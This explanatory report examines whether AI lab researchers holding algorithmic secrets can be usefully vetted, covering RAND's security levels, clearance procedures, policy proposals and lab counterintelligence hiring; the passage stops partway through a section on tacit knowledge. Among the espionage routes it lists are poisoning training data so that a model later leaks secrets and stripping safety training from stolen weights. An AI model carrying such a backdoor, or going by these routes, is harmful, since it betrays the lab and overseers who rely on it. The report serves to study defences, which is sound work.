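# Can AI lab researchers who hold algorithmic secrets be usefully vetted?

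## What are algorithmic secrets, and what does vetting involve?

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished technique, design choice or piece of know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. Leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, once published most of their methods. By 2024 they had largely stopped, according to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay series Situational Awareness brought the phrase "algorithmic secrets" into the debate about AI and espionage. Aschenbrenner wrote that labs have to guard both these secrets and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

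Model weights are stored on servers, but researchers also carry algorithmic secrets in their heads, and they talk to colleagues, go to conferences and change jobs. Rival companies and foreign states want what these researchers know, which has led to proposals to vet them by checking their background, ties and conduct before deciding whether to trust them with access. The proposals borrow from security clearances, which governments grant after an investigation to let a person receive classified information. Clearances were developed for government secrets and for people who accept a lifelong duty of secrecy. AI researchers usually have not accepted such a duty, and may lawfully join a competitor at short notice.

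### What counts as an algorithmic secret

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, gives a usable definition of algorithmic secrets. It calls them "algorithmic insights" and defines them as new techniques and design know-how that make an AI system markedly more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy. The term covers both an idea and the code that implements it, but not model weights, raw data, chips or textbook knowledge. It also covers knowledge of what fails, because that knowledge lets a lab skip expensive experiments. Much of this knowledge comes together in a training recipe, the full set of choices by which a company trains a model: the data mixture, the order of stages, the settings, and what its researchers tried and gave up on.

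The RAND team sorts insights by the stage of a model's life at which they apply. Training secrets concern how a company designs a model and first trains it. A public example is the "Chinchilla" result, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. With a fixed amount of computing power, a lab can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more text. The researchers found that the field had been making its models too large for the amount of text used to train them. This finding can be stated in one sentence, and a lab that had kept it secret would have got better models than its rivals from the same chips.

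Post-training secrets concern what a lab does to a model after that long first stage, usually at low cost. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers from a language model, and a separate model learns from these comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the predictor rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine an adversary who had obtained it earlier. That adversary would not have gained a working model, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on. They do not estimate the size of the head start.

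Inference secrets make a finished model faster, cheaper or better in use. Speculative decoding is an example that is now public. A large language model normally produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece takes a full run of the model. With speculative decoding, a smaller model drafts several pieces ahead, and the large model checks them all at once and keeps the ones it accepts.

According to the RAND study, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a lab whose methods are one year out of date would need about 2.8 times the computing power to reach the same level, and a lab two years out of date would need about eight times as much. But the estimate covers all progress in methods, and labs published the important steps for most of those years, so it is weak evidence of how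 much any single technique is worth to a lab that keeps it secret.

A secret's value also depends on who steals it. A stolen training recipe is little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, though a thief who lacks them can sell it to someone who has them. Post-training and inference techniques require much less of these resources, and a small team can apply them to a model that anyone can download.

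### Properties that affect protection

Secrets of the same kind can differ a great deal in how easily they get out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the differences with four properties:

- **Size** is the amount of information involved. A tuning trick may take a few sentences, which one person can memorise, while a custom training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code.
- **Access** is the range of people who need the secret for their work. A small team can keep some secrets to itself, but others have to reach the engineers and IT staff who run the systems.
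- **Medium** is where the secret lives: in code, design documents, slides for executives, the weights themselves, or only in the skill of the people who do the work.
- **Observability** is how much outsiders can infer from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no trace. The idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, was plain to everyone once such models were on sale.

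They add two properties that affect how much a thief would want the secret. Transferability is how well the secret carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long the secret stays valuable before the field moves past it or another lab finds it independently. This can range from weeks to years.

Vetting helps most when a secret is compact, long-lived, known to only a few people and not revealed by the product. As access widens, there are more people to check. If outsiders can work the secret out from the product, a rival needs no insider, and a secret that lasts only weeks may be worthless before an investigation ends. The RAND team found no strong correlation between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, whose central idea could have leaked in a casual conversation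 at a party.

### What the RAND study rests on

The RAND team presents its work as the first systematic roadmap for protecting algorithmic insights. It consulted twenty experts, ten at a two-day meeting in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately in writing. The experts judged, yes or no, whether each method of attack was feasible and whether defences could counter it, for attackers ranging from an amateur with $1,000 to a leading state prepared to spend $1 billion. The team added up the answers, converted them to a five-point scale, and compared the strength of attack with the strength of defence to find where a proposed level of security was too weak or too strict. It also held eight 45-minute interviews and searched the literature to fill in the reasoning behind the answers.

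The scores are informed opinion about what could work, not a count of leaks, and the team did not try to estimate the damage from any particular theft. Four participants had a background in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence, meaning the recruitment and manipulation of people. The published breakdown lists one person under AI research and one under AI safety. Such a panel can judge well how a foreign intelligence service might approach an employee. It is less able to judge two things on which the case for protection depends: how soon a rival lab would find the same technique unaided, and how much research slows down when colleagues cannot talk freely.

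### Background checks, clearances and nationality rules

"Vetting" can mean several procedures, which differ in who decides and on what grounds. In a company background check, the employer confirms a candidate's identity, past jobs and qualifications, looks for a criminal record, and decides whether to hire them. For a security clearance, the government decides, and it can search records that no employer can. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put new-hire screening at the third of their five security levels and cleared staff, or an equivalent, only at the fifth.

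A nationality rule involves no judgment of character. American export law, for example, treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"), however trustworthy the person is. The rule exempts citizens without any check for debts or divided loyalties.

Only US citizens qualify for security clearances, according to *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions*, a RAND guide for applicants (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026). If labs required clearances, their foreign researchers would ordinarily be excluded before anyone examined their conduct. A lab also cannot get clearances for its staff on its own, because a government agency has to sponsor each person for a job that needs classified information. A company's training technique is not classified merely because it is valuable. To use clearances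 for algorithmic secrets, the government would have to change its rules or bring classified work into the labs.

### How a clearance works

The applicant first gets a conditional job offer and a sponsoring agency, then fills in a long questionnaire and, where required, gives fingerprints. After an initial screening, the agency may grant interim access while the investigation continues.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most federal background investigations. According to its *Investigations & Clearance Process*, DCSA may search the records of police, courts, employers, schools and creditors. Investigators may also contact friends, colleagues, landlords, relatives and neighbours, and may interview the applicant. An applicant who lies or leaves things out risks losing the job and, in some cases, prosecution. Some intelligence and law enforcement agencies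 use a polygraph, but most agencies do not.

The investigation alone took 82 days for high-risk positions in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the government's vetting reforms. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that much of the older official data, from 2020 to 2024, understated how long the clearance process takes.

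Investigators collect the facts, and an adjudicator at the sponsoring agency decides. The adjudicator works from the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (SEAD 4, 2017). It has thirteen headings: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology. Under each, the directive lists circumstances that raise a concern and others that ease it.

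If a researcher's parents live abroad, the adjudicator considers, under "foreign influence", whether contact with them creates a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation, and whether the country has a record of targeting Americans for sensitive information. The concern eases if the parents' situation makes a conflict of loyalty unlikely, or if the researcher has deep and long-standing ties to the United States.

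The adjudicator is supposed to weigh the whole person, including how serious and how recent any misconduct was and whether the person has changed since. But a problem under one heading can be enough for a refusal, and the adjudicator must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. According to the directive, there is "no positive test for allegiance", only negative indicators, so a favourable decision means that nobody found sufficient reason for distrust. None of the thirteen headings deals with a researcher who takes a lawful job at an American rival.

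Approval makes a person eligible for access to classified material. To see it, the person must also need it for the job, sign a nondisclosure agreement and complete any required security briefing.

Checks continue after that. The government used to reinvestigate cleared people at set intervals, but DCSA retired those periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. Cleared contractor staff instead submit an updated questionnaire every five years, under a change DCSA (2026) announced in May. Between questionnaires, the government relies on continuous vetting, which means repeated automated checks on people who already have access. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, computers search criminal, terrorism and financial databases, along with public records, and raise an alert when something turns up. Staff then assess whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing.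 If it is, investigators gather the facts, and adjudicators decide whether the person keeps access. They may work with the person to fix the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance.

About 948,000 employees of private contractors were in the system in September 2026, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled, ExecutiveGov reported. The automated checks scale easily, but some alerts need an investigator's follow-up, which is hard to scale. Those alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review* (2026). Debts, arrests and foreign travel leave records that the checks can find, but an AI researcher could explain a technique over dinner without leaving any. Cleared people must also report changes in their own circumstances, but this helps only if they are honest.

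### When vetting counts as useful

Vetting is useful if it lowers the chance or harm of a leak by more than it costs, compared with the other tools available. Let *p* be the chance that an insider leaks a secret during its shelf life, and *H* the harm if that happens, so that the expected harm is *pH*. If vetting brings the chance down to *p′* and the harm to *H′*, its benefit is *pH − p′H′*. Some of the leaks it prevents would have made little difference, however, because the rival would soon have learned the same thing from a new hire, a released product or its own experiments. If *q* is the chance of that, vetting pays when

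(1 − *q*)(*pH* − *p′H′*) > *C*,

where *C* is the full cost, including delay and the good researchers who fail the process or refuse to go through it.

As an invented example, suppose a leak would do $100 million of harm and vetting cuts the chance of one from 10% to 8%. The benefit is $2 million, or $1 million if there is an even chance that the rival would discover the secret anyway. Trade secret law, nondisclosure duties, export licences and limits on who learns the secret may already have lowered *p*, so only the further reduction from vetting counts as its benefit. If spending the same money on restricting the secret to fewer people would prevent more harm, that would be a better use of it, even though vetting would pay for itself.

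Similarly, one of the four stated goals of the government's own vetting reform is to balance personnel risks against the resources and effort needed to reduce them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to weigh an insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. A company and a government can reach different answers about the same secret, because the company considers its own lost sales while the government considers what a foreign rival would gain.

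## Who wants these researchers vetted, and what is done already?

Proposals to vet AI researchers have come from a former OpenAI employee, a firm that studies AI and national security, a former State Department lawyer and a witness before Congress. They differ on who needs checking, how thoroughly, and how involved the government should be. In 2026 the Trump administration offered labs optional help with vetting. The larger labs have also hired dozens of their own counterintelligence staff.

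### Aschenbrenner's case for protecting secrets first

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that labs need to protect algorithmic secrets from foreign states years before they need to protect model weights as strongly. In his example, a thief who took the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 would gain little without the methods used to build it. But labs were already developing the techniques for much stronger models.

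He thought keeping these secrets could be worth having ten to a hundred times as much computing power. At the pace of progress he assumed, which is close to the RAND figure, that is a lead of roughly two to four years. His estimate therefore depends on American labs staying years ahead if nothing leaks, and on rivals not finding the same techniques themselves.

Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with "basically no background-checking". He guessed that only dozens of people at any one lab needed the key details of a given breakthrough, even if more had to know the general idea. His immediate demand was that labs vet those dozens, separate them from one another's work and monitor them intensively. Labs would do this vetting after reducing the number of people who knew the secrets.

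He pointed to quantitative trading firms as proof that companies can keep secrets. People in the business had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. This is encouraging for secrecy in general but is weak evidence about vetting, because high pay, restrictive contracts or small teams may explain the firms' success.

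Aschenbrenner expected that a private company could not protect its secrets once China made AI its top espionage target. At that point he wanted the government to impose security clearances, regular tests of employees' integrity, and constant monitoring, and to confine research to the secure rooms that officials use for classified work. He also wanted "substantially reduced freedoms to leave", which is the demand furthest from current practice.

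He accepted that such measures would slow research. A lab that took them alone might lose ground to its competitors, so he saw a case for all labs taking them together. He reasoned that if security made research 10% slower, the United States would still keep 90% of its progress as a lead over China, whereas without security it would keep none. This comparison assumes that everything leaks without the measures and nothing leaks with them. In the notation used earlier, *p* is close to 1 and both *p′* and *q* are close to 0, which is the most favourable case for vetting.

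### Gladstone AI on insiders with ties to China

The strongest claims about insiders come from Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study for their firm, Gladstone AI. They write that a large fraction of the researchers at leading American labs are Chinese nationals, and that the Chinese Communist Party uses people with family, financial or other ties to mainland China, including some US citizens, as intelligence sources. A check on each person's ties might find the US citizens whom a rule based on nationality would miss.

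Harris and Harris conclude that all the leading labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". Over a year, they interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals, former special forces operators, and researchers and executives at the labs. Many of the people they quote are anonymous, and they have blacked out parts of the text, so an outsider cannot check much of what they report. One researcher told them of a running joke that the researcher's employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on all its work. The joke shows that staff were worried, but they may have known no more about any spying than anyone else.

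The study also lists public cases in which a Chinese hacking group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, state-backed hackers obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft, and a former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets. Only the Google engineer was an insider. Even if foreign spies have penetrated every lab, they may have done it mostly by hacking, which vetting would not have prevented.

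Harris and Harris also report a risk in giving labs more power to monitor their staff. A former researcher told them that labs were trying to crack down on technical employees they suspected of talking to the government. They also mention Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. A monitoring programme meant to catch spies could also catch employees who report poor security.

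### Matching the check to the access

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, and his co-author Schnabel want vetting for a different reason, which is to let foreign researchers stay. They wrote Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) weeks after the Commerce Department had briefly required a licence for any foreign person to use two Anthropic models. They propose that labs scale each check to the harm a person's access could do, as the government already does when it grades its own positions:

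- For most employees, the lab would check only their legal status and whether they appear on government lists of restricted people.
- Employees who use unreleased models, or who test whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, would face a review of their contacts. The lab would look for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there.
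- The few who could copy out model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation. The lab would use a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting, and would adapt the government's own adjudicative guidelines.

This would be much cheaper than vetting everyone thoroughly. But the tiers depend on what a person can do with a model, and a researcher may know a valuable training recipe without being able to copy any weights. Khawam and Schnabel count source code as sensitive, so the tiers would cover some of these researchers. To cover the rest, a lab would have to record who knows which secret. If someone later failed a check, the lab could cancel their password but would have no way to take back the secrets they already knew.

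According to Khawam and Schnabel, the Security Level 5 Task Force, named after the top level of RAND's security scale, has proposed graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls in its draft standard for AI labs.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND go into more detail about which measures belong at which level. Each of their five levels is meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one below, and each includes all the measures of the lower levels. The first level adds no new measures for personnel. The others add these:

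| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main personnel measures added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Exit procedures for people who leave, security training, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Screening of new hires, spot checks, software that flags unusual behaviour on company systems |
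| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Reporting of relationships, strict rules on foreign travel, surveillance for insider risk, review of publications, compulsory holidays and job rotation |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Cleared staff or an equivalent for specific secrets, travel restrictions, no remote work, living quarters on site |

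The compulsory holidays at level 4 can catch people who are hiding something, because a colleague who takes over may notice irregularities that the absent employee would otherwise have covered up. Job rotation also limits how long anyone works with sensitive material unsupervised. Both measures can work on someone who passed every check at hiring. A duty to report new relationships can too, but only if the employee is honest.

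The RAND team relies mainly on compartmentalization, dividing up secrets so that no one learns the whole set, to protect a lab against spies planted by a foreign state. It considers these spies hard to detect even at level 4, and describes cleared staff at level 5 as a "more direct (though still imperfect) defense". The RAND design therefore allows for the possibility that some disloyal people may get through, and tries to limit what each of them can take.

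The higher levels are much more demanding. The RAND team thinks that most labs could adopt level 2 quickly, and it compares level 3 with what defence contractors and other regulated firms already do. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a lab works, and some of their measures may be impossible without the government's help. A lab also can't build a supply of cleared researchers at short notice, so the team advises any lab that may need one to start planning years ahead.

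### What the government offers and what it requires

President Trump made the main federal offer of help on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the secretaries of War and Energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) until 3 October to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the country's most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, as well as sharing intelligence about threats, staging joint mock attacks and improving the security of data centres.

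The order requires officials to develop the partnerships, but it does not require any company to join one, and a partnership need not involve vetting. A lab cannot insist on receiving help either, because the memorandum creates no rights enforceable against the government. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's main policies, but those policies concern the AI that the government itself uses and do not mention vetting lab staff. The public text may not be the whole policy, since the president also ordered a classified annex.

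The memorandum leaves practical questions open, including which employees agencies would check, by what standard, and what would happen to someone who failed. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that agencies keep sensitive counterintelligence information to themselves and send the lab only a recommendation about access. The lab would then benefit from records that no employer can search, but it would be acting on advice it could not verify, and the researcher might have no way to respond.

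The memorandum also calls for a reserve of AI experts from outside government who would support federal agencies when needed. This could give some lab researchers the agency sponsor they need for a clearance, but the clearance would cover the government's secrets, not their employer's.

Several former officials asked for more attention to espionage against AI companies at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, which covered threats to the United States 25 years after the September 11 attacks. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that the long focus on terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking China's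 efforts to place spies in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, suggested that AI could help detect human spies.

In Defense One's account, the witnesses wanted intelligence agencies to devote more resources to protecting AI companies, and none asked for lab staff to be vetted. Defense One also reports that executive orders task the FBI and the intelligence agencies with protecting quantum computing research from foreign spies, but that the White House has set up no equivalent counterintelligence framework for AI.

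David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, made a more specific request in later testimony to the same committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*. He said that much of the country's most sensitive technology sat in government laboratories and classified programmes during the Cold War, but that private labs now hold it. He wants the government to share classified intelligence about threats with the labs and support vetting and investigations. In return, the labs would meet "serious standards" for monitoring and for access to sensitive systems.

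Feith wants counterintelligence to be part of any federal framework for frontier AI, but he does not say whether a law should impose these standards on the labs. For startups whose technology becomes strategically important, he proposes that the government start with voluntary help. Stronger obligations could follow if a company received classified information, sensitive contracts or other government access. If the same approach applied to AI labs, a lab could avoid any duty to vet by declining government work.

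Congress has also considered a plan for protecting AI that borrows from clearance policy. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, describes a provision in the Intelligence Authorization Act for an "AI Security Playbook". The playbook would cover insider threats, clearance decisions, cybersecurity and the protection of model weights, and the director of national intelligence would have to consult AI developers. The site presents cleared professionals as essential to a secure AI programme, though it has a commercial interest in demand for them. The playbook would guide the government's work with developers rather than require private labs to clear their researchers.

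By December, two months after the deadline for the partnerships, the NSA was saying publicly that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" the labs' "models, research, and people", and that it was working with the labs to defend against them (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency's statement did not mention vetting or say what help the labs were getting.

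### What the labs do themselves

The labs' own efforts have grown quickly. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work that year, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports these figures from a Reuters count based on workforce data from Revelio Labs. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year.

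Judging by these counts, labs now spend substantial money on the problem, but the counts cover more than vetting. One job Anthropic was advertising in November was for a threat-intelligence engineer, a role that usually involves studying outside attackers. The labs may also struggle to keep hiring at this rate. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience. Labs that want thorough background investigations will all need some of the same people.

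Anthropic has gone furthest in describing checks on its own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation, which reported that Anthropic recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching employees. The company told the newspaper that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. That would put it at level 3 or above on the RAND scale for some measures, but "strict" is vague, and the summary does not give details of what the company checks or how many applicants it rejects.

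Anthropic also warned investors, in a filing before its stock market listing in November, that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to try. A careful identity check should catch many of them. In the same filing, the company warned that foreign states and competitors could pressure employees after they join. A check at hiring does much less to prevent this, because the employee may have been honest when the company ran it.

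The newspaper's reporting on OpenAI and Meta is mostly about physical access. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and it uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These barriers reduce the number of people who see or overhear secrets, but they don't address the risk from researchers who work inside. In October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a listening device in a company conference room.

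How much labs do voluntarily depends on their incentives. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders did not care that China had probably penetrated it. He guessed that they expected to be punished lightly, if at all, for poor security, but to lose their power and their chance at glory if they fell behind in the race. He admitted that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking, and the hiring since then suggests that the labs' priorities have changed. But labs are still under the same competitive pressure, which favours measures that do not slow research, such as turnstiles and more security staff, over measures that would limit whom they can hire.

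### What opponents fear

Much of the opposition is to excluding foreign researchers. The Information reported that administration officials suggested barring foreign employees at American labs from the most advanced models, but that industry opposition kept the proposal out of an executive order in June. Khawam and Schnabel, who support vetting, warn that a ban would "push the field's best researchers toward foreign competitors". They make the same complaint about any vetting that treats "every foreign national as a presumptive risk", since many of the people who built America's lead in AI came from abroad.

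Their own proposal does not entirely avoid this problem. A Chinese researcher in San Francisco who often visits her parents in Shanghai travels regularly and has continuing contacts abroad, so a review of foreign ties could well flag her even though no rule mentions her nationality. Whether this amounts to exclusion depends on what the lab does next. It could ask about the contacts and let her carry on, or decide that hiring people like her is too much trouble.

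Some academics fear that using AI to screen Pentagon-funded professors for ties to China could lead to a repeat of the China Initiative, C4ISRNET (2026) reported. Under that program, the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges. University researchers publish much of their work, while AI lab researchers are paid to keep theirs secret, but vetting either group risks mistaking an ordinary collaboration for disloyalty. David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, defended automated tools as a way to find patterns in large datasets, but said that human analysts have to judge context and intent.

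Similar concerns came up in June 2026 at a hearing of the House committee on China. Some witnesses argued that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others cautioned against broad measures aimed at China, according to *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026).

Security experts also disagree about how much disruption is worthwhile. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted overwhelmingly saw insiders and foreign recruiters as primary risks and agreed that personnel security deserves investment, but they split over measures that would damage productivity, collaboration and a lab's culture. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. They disagreed about whether a particular lab's secrets are valuable enough to justify the disruption.

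## Why is knowledge harder to guard than model weights?

A lab can lock model weights in a data centre, but its researchers have to write down, discuss and remember their methods to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to interfere with research more when a lab protects algorithmic secrets than when it protects weights. Bans on remote work and limits on travel are controversial partly because they intrude so much on researchers' lives, and a lab that had only weights to protect could do without many such measures.

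### What a thief has to carry away

Suppose a model's weights consist of a trillion numbers, called parameters, each stored in one byte. The file is then about one terabyte, and a thief would need about 22 hours to copy it out over a connection of 100 megabits a second. A twenty-page write-up of a training recipe might contain 60,000 characters, or about 60 kilobytes, and would cross the same connection in about five thousandths of a second.

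A lab can exploit the size of its weights by limiting how fast data leaves the servers that hold them. The same limit does almost nothing to protect the recipe:

| Outgoing speed | Model weights (1 terabyte) | Training recipe (60 kilobytes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 5 thousandths of a second |
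| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | Half a second |
| 10 kilobits a second | 25 years | 48 seconds |

The lab has to enforce the limit on everyone, because anyone with unthrottled access could easily copy the weights, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). It also has to stop people from plugging in storage devices, since a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Both are ordinary engineering problems, and solving them doesn't depend on any particular employee's loyalty.

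A thief who wants the recipe may not need a network connection, because they could hear it from someone who knows it. Twenty pages take a little over an hour to read aloud. An experienced listener would need much less time, because most of any recipe is standard practice and only the unusual choices are secret. When the RAND team sorted its notes from the expert workshop, it used a 30-minute call as its example of how someone might pass on an insight. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the Security Level 5 Task Force, said that a secret can be just a couple of lines of code.

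A lab's full training code falls in between. Fifty thousand lines come to about two megabytes, which can be sent over a network in a fraction of a second but is far too much to memorise. An insider who wants the code has to copy files, so the lab can install software that blocks or flags the attempt. Technical barriers like this can give code a fair amount of protection, though they do very little to protect the idea behind it.

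### Who can reach it, and who can lose access

Few people need to handle the weights file itself. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's study of algorithmic secrets and its earlier one on weights, told AI Frontiers that most work in the labs would not require direct read access to a leading model's full weights. Researchers can query a model or run experiments on it through software that never gives them the file. RAND's study of weights recommends that labs keep weights only on servers, not laptops, from the second of its five security levels upward. In May 2025 Thiergart said that researchers' laptops still sometimes held weights, but she expected labs to confine them increasingly to data centres.

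Algorithmic secrets are more scattered than model weights. They turn up in chat logs, notebooks, abandoned versions of code and drafts of conference talks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a researcher who selects training data asking a colleague how a new recipe depends on the data. She needs only a summary, but the colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can see, and she downloads it to her laptop. The lab keeps no record of who read the recipe, so it cannot work out afterwards how many copies exist.

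The lab could fix part of this by keeping the document on its own servers and recording everyone who opened it. But if forty people read the recipe and one of them explained it to a friend two months later, the record would show only who had read it.

Leaks of knowledge are also harder to detect than theft of weights. A terabyte leaving a data centre over many hours produces traffic that can set off an alarm, while a conversation produces none. The lab may later see a rival release a much better model, but the rival could have made the same discovery independently. The RAND framework includes a "canary trap", in which a lab circulates slightly different versions of a recipe so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. This works only if the lab sees the leaked copy. A rival that uses the recipe in private has no reason to publish it, and an insider who passes on only the main idea may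 leave out the altered detail.

If a lab cancels an employee's password, they lose the use of its models but keep every technique they have learned. Former employees may not even realise that something they know is a secret, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. The lab cannot recover weights that a thief has copied either, so this difference applies only to people who had permission to use them.

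Continuous vetting can only partly protect knowledge. Suppose a lab gets an alert about a researcher's debts during her third year and suspends her access. She stops learning new secrets, but she keeps what she has already learned. The suspension helps most if the field moves so fast that her old secrets soon lose their value. A lab therefore has more reason to finish its checks before telling someone a secret than before letting them use a model, because it can't take back the secret.

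Keeping weights on a server does not fully protect them. Competitors can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation, and researchers have extracted parts of an OpenAI model using only queries. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to put an AI system online and know that nobody can extract sensitive information from it. But these attacks go through the lab's own systems, so the lab can limit and record the queries.

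### One model or many

Someone who steals weights can run the model at once, without doing any research. They can also strip out the safety training the company added before release, as Thiergart noted. But they have only one model, which falls behind as the field advances. The weights may reveal some of the methods used to make the model, but not all of them.

A stolen technique gives what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage", because the thief can apply it to several generations of models and adapt it to their own equipment. A technique that halves training costs, for example, would save a rival $50 million on a model that would have cost $100 million, and save money again on the next one.

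A lab can therefore protect weights mainly by controlling machines, but the safety of its ideas depends mainly on the people who know them. The strictest RAND security level would forbid staff to discuss protected insights outside approved secure areas, even privately. Software can't stop a researcher from breaking that rule in conversation, so the lab has to trust her to follow it and might never find out if she didn't. This is the best reason for vetting researchers, but it also means that a lab has little to fall back on when vetting fails.

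### The routes that worried RAND's experts

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal algorithmic secrets. They took 38 of them from RAND's earlier study of weights and added six:

- drawing secrets out of employees in conversation (elicitation);
- learning them from former employees;
- watching or listening from outside a building;
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it;
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen;
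- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets itself.

The first five work because a person can quickly see, hear or remember a valuable secret. None of them would be much use for copying a terabyte of model weights. In a 2016 Ponemon Institute experiment, which the RAND team cites, hired testers tried to get sensitive information by sight at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half took less than 15 minutes. The companies were not AI labs, but a researcher's screen or whiteboard is no harder to read than anyone else's. The OpenAI engineer arrested in October is accused of trying another of these routes, a hidden microphone.

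The experts at the RAND workshop consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence. Besides elicitation and former employees, this category covers bribery, blackmail, seduction, planting a spy among job applicants, and pressuring a company through investments or grants. The experts judged some routes feasible even for the weakest attacker RAND considered, an amateur with a few days to spend. These included former employees, exposed passwords, badly configured systems, deceptive messages and tampered software. Such routes generally succeed because of the defender's mistakes, so the attacker needs little skill.

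The RAND team does not publish the experts' ratings for individual routes, so readers cannot tell how much higher the human routes scored. Even a high rating for human routes would not mean that vetting is the best defence against them. A background check might reveal debts that would make a bribe tempting, relatives abroad whom a foreign state could threaten, or a planted applicant's false history. It does much less about elicitation, which works even on loyal people. AI researchers are used to open discussion and may not know which details their employer considers secret, and a friendly stranger at a conference can exploit both. Training staff to recognise elicitation addresses this more directly than investigating their finances.

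Vetting does even less to stop a passer-by from reading a screen or an outsider from hiding a microphone. It also cannot prevent accidental leaks through a lab's own AI tools. A coding assistant that can search all of a company's code may show even a carefully vetted employee a technique that the company meant to keep from them.

### Why a stolen recipe may not be enough

Another person can't always use a recipe that someone carries away, though this comparison has so far assumed they can. Much of a recipe may be tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by doing something and find hard to write down. Michael Polanyi, the chemist who developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century, observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives a definition by the researchers Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who contrast tacit knowledge with explicit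 knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents or computer files. People can't effectively pass on tacit knowledge by such impersonal means.

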